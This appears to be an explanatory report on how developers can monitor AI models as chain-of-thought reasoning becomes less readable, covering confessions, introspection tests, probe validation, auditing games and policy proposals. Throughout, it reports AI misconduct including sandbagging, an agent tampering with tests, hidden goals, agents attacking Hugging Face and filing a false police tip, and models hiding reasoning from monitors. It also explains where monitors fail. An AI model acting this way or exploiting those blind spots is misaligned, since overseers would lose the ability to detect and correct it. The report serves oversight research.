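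Another concern is that training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for its work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only for the report. The honesty training can't affect how the model does its tasks. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit simple factual mistakes later admitted hidden goals in adversarial tests.

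### Asking follow-up questions

An overseer can also question a model that hasn't been trained to confess. In the work that introduced its monitorability suite, OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor then read the model's response, including any new CoT.

The questions improved monitorability on average across the suite and four OpenAI reasoning models, especially when the model had put little effort into its original reasoning. Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new CoTs improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answers to the questions. OpenAI concluded that the models disclosed little to the user and more in their reasoning. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that asking agents questions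 while they worked added evidence for later review, but the agents' answers brought no consistent further benefit.

Follow-up questioning is only partly a substitute for the CoT, because much of its value comes from producing more CoT to read. It suits a model that reasons openly but briefly. It would help much less with a model that reasons in its activations or can keep a forbidden subject out of its written reasoning. An overseer can limit the extra computation by questioning the model only in suspicious cases.

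Direct questions can still expose an inconsistency, as they did when Claude Mythos 5's answers contradicted the excuses in its reasoning.

### Whether models can describe their own workings

Even an honest model can report only the information it has about itself. To test whether its reports are accurate, researchers need to know something about its internal state, so they alter that state themselves. In *concept injection*, they record the activations associated with a word such as "bread", add them to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated prompt, and ask whether it detects an injected thought.

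Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

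Others have tried similar tests on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B and a version of it with the activations associated with refusing requests removed. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) altered the activations for one sentence in a list and asked the model which sentence had been altered. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had changed at all.

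| Model | What it had to report | Success | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Notice and name a concept | About 20% | 0% false alarms |
| Gemma 3 27B | Notice a concept | 10.8% | 0% false alarms |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | Notice a concept | 63.8% | 7.3% false alarms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Which of 10 sentences changed | Up to 88% | 10% by guessing |
| OLMo 3 32B | Which of 9 sentences changed | 37.7% or 89.6% | 11.1% by guessing |
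| Eight open models | Whether anything changed | AUC of 0.5007 | AUC of 0.5 by guessing |

Both OLMo figures come from the same model, which did well when Rubin and colleagues altered the first layer and much worse when they altered a slightly later one. A simple probe could also find the altered sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. The location of the change is thus easy to detect, and a model that reports it correctly may have no broader access to its own computation.

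Yes-or-no questions raise a different problem, because an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found that this entirely explained Llama's apparent success at noticing injections. It doesn't seem to explain the Claude results, because Lindsey checked unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a model can notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used ordinary text to push four open models towards a concept without editing their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, even after instructions to distinguish injections from the effects of text.

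Models often contain the information they fail to report. Probes on two of Ferrara's models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained to report them did so almost perfectly. The Gemma result also suggests that training models to refuse requests suppresses some accurate reports. However, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that the lack of a report is weak evidence that a state is absent. An injected pain state affected a model's behaviour and a probe could read it, yet no way of asking produced more reports of it than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

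Injected activations are also artificial, and an overseer usually wants to know what influenced an ordinary decision. Plunkett (2025) comes closer in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. The models could accurately report those weights, and further training improved their reports on other decisions too. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it. Such knowledge could reveal a lasting bias, but it wouldn't explain why the calendar agent edited the test on one occasion.

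#### Reporting trained-in habits

A model's stored knowledge may be enough to show whether training has given it a bad habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a Llama model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its habit when asked.

The adapter was tested on 56 other models that had hidden habits and had learned not to report them. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. The adapter also partly worked on a model with 52 habits that all served a hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. The model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it, but it never reported the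 aim.

The main weakness is false alarms, since the adapter often makes a model claim habits from the training set that it doesn't have. With the adapter, two models that secretly sandbagged claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. If one model in 100 sandbagged, a single claim would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%. The adapter still did better than ten earlier detection methods, none of which could reliably identify those two models.

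### What each method needs from the model

Action monitoring doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so a model can't defeat it by writing less or lying about its motives. To evade it, the model has to act in a way that looks harmless or alter the record of its actions. Confessions work only if the model is honest and realises that it broke an instruction. Reports on internal states and habits also require self-knowledge, because an honest model with a mistaken view of itself will give a false account.

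Methods that rely on the model's own words can fail in several of the same ways as the CoT. Punishing a model for what it admits would teach it to stop admitting things, just as penalising its CoT can teach it to cheat without mentioning it there. The same model writes both the CoT and the confession, usually with the CoT in its context, so a false excuse in the CoT may reappear in the confession. A model that controls its reasoning as well as Astra does might also be able to control what it confesses. Agreement between a model's CoT and its confession is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a log of its actions.

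All of these methods could miss an influence that the model doesn't notice. The patient's sex may have been such an influence in the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues. The final diagnosis wouldn't reveal it, and the model would have nothing to confess if it had broken no instruction and was unaware of the effect.

Substitutes for the CoT work less well for detecting sandbagging than for detecting most other misconduct. A log of actions shows only wrong answers, and models' confessions have sometimes left out the motive. Introspection adapters provide a signal but raise many false alarms. By contrast, deleting data or attacking a server leaves a record that an overseer can check regardless of what the model says.

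## How to validate a substitute and decide when to rely on it

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. This makes substitutes for that reasoning hard to validate. To test a probe for sandbagging, a researcher needs runs in which the model sandbagged. The easiest way to find them is to look for runs in which the model wrote that it would, but the researcher is then grading the probe against the signal it is meant to replace.

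Suppose the calendar agent completes 1,000 jobs and cheats in 100. Its CoT mentions the cheating in 60 of those jobs and omits it in the other 40. The developer labels the jobs by reading the CoT, and so counts 60 as cheating and 940 as honest. The developer then compares two probes, neither of which flags any job that was actually honest.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 60 cheats the agent wrote about | 54 | 48 |
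| Flags among the 40 silent cheats | 4 | 32 |
| Recall according to the CoT labels | 90% | 80% |
| Apparent false alarms | 4 | 32 |
| True recall | 58% | 80% |

Probe A misses 36 of the 40 silent cheats, which are the runs the developer needs a substitute for. The developer would still pick it, because it seems to have higher recall and fewer false alarms. A new probe trained on the same labels would learn to classify silent cheating as honest work.

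The labels become less accurate as the model writes down less of its reasoning. They would be nearly right if the agent mentioned 95 of its 100 cheats, but wrong about most of them if it mentioned only 20. This gives developers a reason to calibrate substitutes on models that still reason openly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has so far relied partly on the CoT, although actions and activations can also make a model monitorable. After testing Astra, OpenAI stressed the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the CoT. A developer that waits may not notice the CoT becoming less informative. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

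### Comparing both signals on the same cases

A developer can avoid circular labels with a procedure like this:

1. Define the property so precisely that two people would label the same run the same way. "The agent changed an expected value without working out which value was right" is clear enough, while "the agent was deceptive" is not.
2. Label the runs without using the CoT.
3. Run the CoT monitor and the substitute on the same cases, with both thresholds set in advance to give the same false-alarm rate.
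4. Record which cases each one caught, and have people examine those that only one caught.
5. Repeat the comparison after every stage of training, using new runs from the updated model.

Getting the labels is usually the hardest part. For test tampering, software can supply them by undoing the agent's edits, as Baker and colleagues did. For sandbagging, a researcher can compare a model's answers with those it gives under normal instructions, as OpenAI did with Astra. For other properties, people have to examine the work itself, which is slow.

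The model under test should have no influence over the labels. IAPS notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software used in their own evaluations, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage the tests. The judges that label the training cases should also be different from those that label the test cases, to avoid the weakness in the study by Alfano and colleagues.

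A high overall score can also be misleading. When the calendar agent writes "I'll change the expected value", its activations represent those words, and a probe may respond to them rather than to the decision. The developer should report the probe's recall separately for runs with little or no written reasoning. If the probe catches 85% of cheats when the agent writes openly and 30% when it doesn't, it mostly detects what the CoT already shows and won't replace it.

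How many bad runs does such a test need? Suppose a substitute misses a share m of bad runs. The chance that it catches all n runs in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n when n is large

If a substitute catches every one of 300 bad runs, its miss rate is probably at most about 1%. With 30 runs, that limit rises to about 10%. OpenAI requires only three bad runs to report a score for some of its tests, and a substitute that misses 63% of cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

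Those limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one monitor in an AISI study missed 0.2% to 0.5% of sabotage in basic tests and up to 23% in harder ones. A developer that reported only the basic result would understate the monitor's highest miss rate by a factor of at least 46.

If retesting shows that a probe needs refitting, the developer should refit it on some of the new labelled runs and score it on the rest. It also helps to keep at least one substitute out of the model's training, so that the model never learns to satisfy it.

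In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), the testing group Apollo Research proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and are themselves trustworthy. Coverage is easy to overlook. A substitute that catches 95% of the bad runs it sees, but sees only 60% of the company's traffic, catches about 57% of all bad runs if they are spread evenly. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

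### Planted traits and auditing games

Researchers can be more certain of their labels if they create the misbehaviour themselves. They train a model to have a chosen trait, such as giving wrong answers about chemistry whenever a question looks like part of a test, and often train it to deny the trait as well. They call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Several methods for reading activations and eliciting self-reports first succeeded on model organisms.

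A fair test also needs control models. If only the sandbagging model has had extra training, a probe might detect that training rather than the sandbagging, so the controls should get a similar amount of training on something harmless. In a test for sandbagging on chemistry, some controls should also be bad at chemistry, because an auditor has to distinguish a model that hides its knowledge from one that has none.

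In a blind auditing game, a red team builds the models and a blue team investigates them without knowing which ones have the trait. The blue team gives its verdicts before the red team reveals which ones do. Blinding matters because an investigator who knows that a model sandbags can keep adjusting a method until it gives the right answer, or interpret an ambiguous result as sandbagging.

AISI published the results of an auditing game in December 2025 that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Comparing so many methods is useful, but it also gives luck more chances. Suppose a game has six models, each equally likely to be a sandbagger. A method that guesses will classify all six correctly once in 64 attempts. If ten methods all guessed independently, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be

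1 − (63/64)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

With twelve models, it would be about 0.2%. Asking each model thousands of questions doesn't solve this problem, because the answers all come from the same few models. So a developer needs to test a winning method in a second game with new models before relying on it.

In the institute's wider research on sandbagging, deception probes did well at first, while a language model that saw only outward behaviour did worse as the tasks became harder. The probes also did worse in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models with planted traits. The ten earlier methods that Shenoy and colleagues tried were no more reliable. No published method can yet be trusted to rule out sandbagging on its own.

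### How far planted traits resemble natural ones

A planted trait may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually train it into the model with a narrow set of examples, which could leave one strong, simple pattern in the activations, whereas a trait that emerged during months of reinforcement learning might be mixed up with the model's ordinary skills. But a planted trait can also be harder to find, since a red team may work hard to conceal it, while a model that developed a bad trait by accident may have no tendency to hide it.

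Earlier results suggest that the difference between artificial tests and real use matters. The deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested failed to transfer from lies told on instruction to lies told under pressure, even though both were artificial. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, is meaningful, and about whether a model trained to be honest or transparent would remain so in real use.

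Researchers can estimate part of the gap between a detector's performance on planted traits and on natural ones by planting the same trait in several ways, such as through worked examples, invented documents and rewards. They fit the detector on models made with all but one of these methods, then test it on models made with the remaining one. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, they have little reason to expect more than 50% on a natural case. If recall stays high, that is encouraging, but natural traits could still differ from all the planted ones. A failure on planted traits is more informative than a success, because a detector that can't find a trait its designers know how to create is a poor candidate to replace the CoT.

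Natural cases are realistic, but the developer has records only of incidents that someone noticed, which may be easier to detect than the rest. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses activation probes first, then several AI reviewers, then people. The company tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it. This mixture makes sense because simulated attacks come with reliable labels, and audits of ordinary traffic can turn up misconduct that no incident report mentions.

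### What two signals catch together

A substitute needn't match the CoT monitor by itself if a developer uses both and investigates whenever either raises a flag. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same cases. If m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad runs that both miss is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When each detector misses 20% of cases, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and the pair misses 4%. If both miss exactly the same cases, φ is 1 and the pair misses 20%, so the substitute adds nothing. If each detector catches everything the other misses, the pair misses no cases.

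A developer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on bad runs with independent labels. Suppose it has 200 of them.

| | Substitute catches it | Substitute misses it |
|---|---|---|
| CoT monitor catches it | 144 | 16 |
| CoT monitor misses it | 16 | 24 |

Each detector misses 40 of the 200 bad runs, or 20%. Both miss 24, or 12%, which is three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between about 7% and 17%, so the developer can reject the assumption of independence. The substitute catches 80% of bad runs overall, but only 16 of the 40 that the CoT monitor misses, and that 40% is the best guide to what it would add.

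The developer can't get this information from flagged runs alone. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both, but this method assumes that the rounds are independent. The developer can't assume the same of the detectors, because their independence is what needs to be checked. Each detector caught 160 bad runs, and 144 of these were caught by both, so the method would estimate a total of 160 × 160/144, or about 178. Since the two detectors together caught 176, the developer would conclude that only two bad runs had escaped, when 24 had.

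Two detectors that work in completely different ways can still miss the same runs, because some misconduct is harder to detect by any method. Suppose half the bad runs involve deleting data, which each detector misses 5% of the time, and half involve sandbagging, which each misses 35% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 0.25% of the deletions and 12.25% of the sandbagging will get past both detectors. That is 6.25% of all bad runs, whereas multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates of 20% would give 4%. Nearly all the runs that both miss are sandbagging. Developers should report how often both detectors miss each kind of misconduct.

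Some pairs of signals may fail together for more specific reasons. A confession may repeat a false excuse from the CoT. Two monitors built from the same language model may have the same blind spots. An agent trying to avoid detection would favour actions that neither detector notices, so the overlap in misses measured on careless misconduct could be far lower than the overlap on deliberate misconduct.

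Using both signals also produces more false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless runs, the pair flags up to 2%, and reviewers may have twice as much to read. For a fair comparison, the developer should also check what it would gain by dropping the substitute, lowering the CoT monitor's threshold, and spending the extra reading time on the additional runs the monitor flags.

The CoT monitor and the substitute together will miss more as the CoT becomes less monitorable. If the CoT monitor in the table eventually caught nothing, the combined miss rate would rise from 12% to the substitute's 20%, assuming the substitute didn't get worse. A developer that wouldn't accept a 20% miss rate isn't ready to lose the CoT, even if the current 12% is acceptable.

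### Who has proposed rules, and what they require

Several organisations have proposed rules for deciding when monitoring is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a rule about substitutes. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, offer similar insight. In January 2026, it judged that they did not yet. It also wants developers to publish monitorability scores and use them in decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. But it sets no minimum score and says other considerations may override its advice. For example, rewarding individual steps of reasoning might make a model safer overall, even though it means training the CoT.

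A developer could turn "similar insight" into a testable standard by requiring a substitute to catch at least as many independently labelled cases as the CoT monitor did on the last model that reasoned openly, with the same number of false alarms. The comparison has to use the earlier model because a CoT monitor that has already deteriorated would be too easy to match.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If a safety case relies on reading the CoT and monitorability falls, the developer has to supply new evidence or accept a weaker case. OpenAI has shown that it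 can enforce this kind of rule internally by pausing Astra workloads that lacked its new safeguards until they complied.

On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern monitorability, and perplexity would be one of the measures that show when a model has reached a threshold. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

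That criticism is fair as long as the numbers are missing. The proposal does address a real obstacle, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors. Under shared rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do. But someone would also have to review the evidence and have the power to require a pause.

Governments have so far concentrated on disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that developers file monitorability reports with the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. A 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. These filings let regulators see a decline in monitorability, but they don't set a minimum standard.

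A developer that validates its substitutes only just before public release leaves earlier internal use of the model uncovered. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to plan for risks from using their own models internally.

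The UK's AISI prefers to develop good practice with the industry. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, though the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. This caution is understandable, since AISI also considers the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood (*Technical primer*, 2026). Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, design systems to preserve oversight, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

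O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. Their examples include the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a police department.

A substitute may need to provide more information for accountability than for detection. In the Hugging Face case, investigators relied on the CoT to establish the agents' motives. A probe that scored the attack 0.93 might have stopped it in time, but an investigator could learn very little from that score about why the attack happened.

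### Arguments about fixed thresholds

A fixed minimum score can stop a gradual decline that a rule comparing each model only with the previous one would allow. Suppose a model has a monitorability score of 0.80, and each new model loses 5% of its predecessor's score. No single drop looks alarming, but after five releases the score is 0.62.

The main objection to a required score is that it depends on how the developer measures it, so 0.80 on one company's suite may mean worse oversight than 0.70 on another's. A regulator would have to specify the whole test and update it as models became too capable for its tasks. A required score would also give developers a reason to train for the test, and it wouldn't protect against a model that wrote more openly in tests than elsewhere.

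Perplexity avoids some of these problems because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But companies can't compare their values directly if their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same sentence a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If one splits the sentence into 20 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(40/20) = 4. If the other splits it into 10, its perplexity is 2^(40/10) = 16, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Companies would have to agree on a common text and measure perplexity per character or byte. Even then, the threshold would miss later changes in training, such as the rise in Astra's control over its CoT during reinforcement learning.

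Given these objections, a number shouldn't settle the decision, but it could still trigger closer examination. A company could agree in advance that if its CoT monitor's recall on a fixed, independently labelled set fell below 80%, it would give its agents no new permissions until it had repeated the full comparison. It could then decide separately for each property. For the calendar agent, the company might accept action monitoring alone for test tampering, because software can undo the agent's edits and expose the cheat. For safety research, where a deliberately poor result may look like an honest one, it might keep using an older model whose reasoning it can still read.
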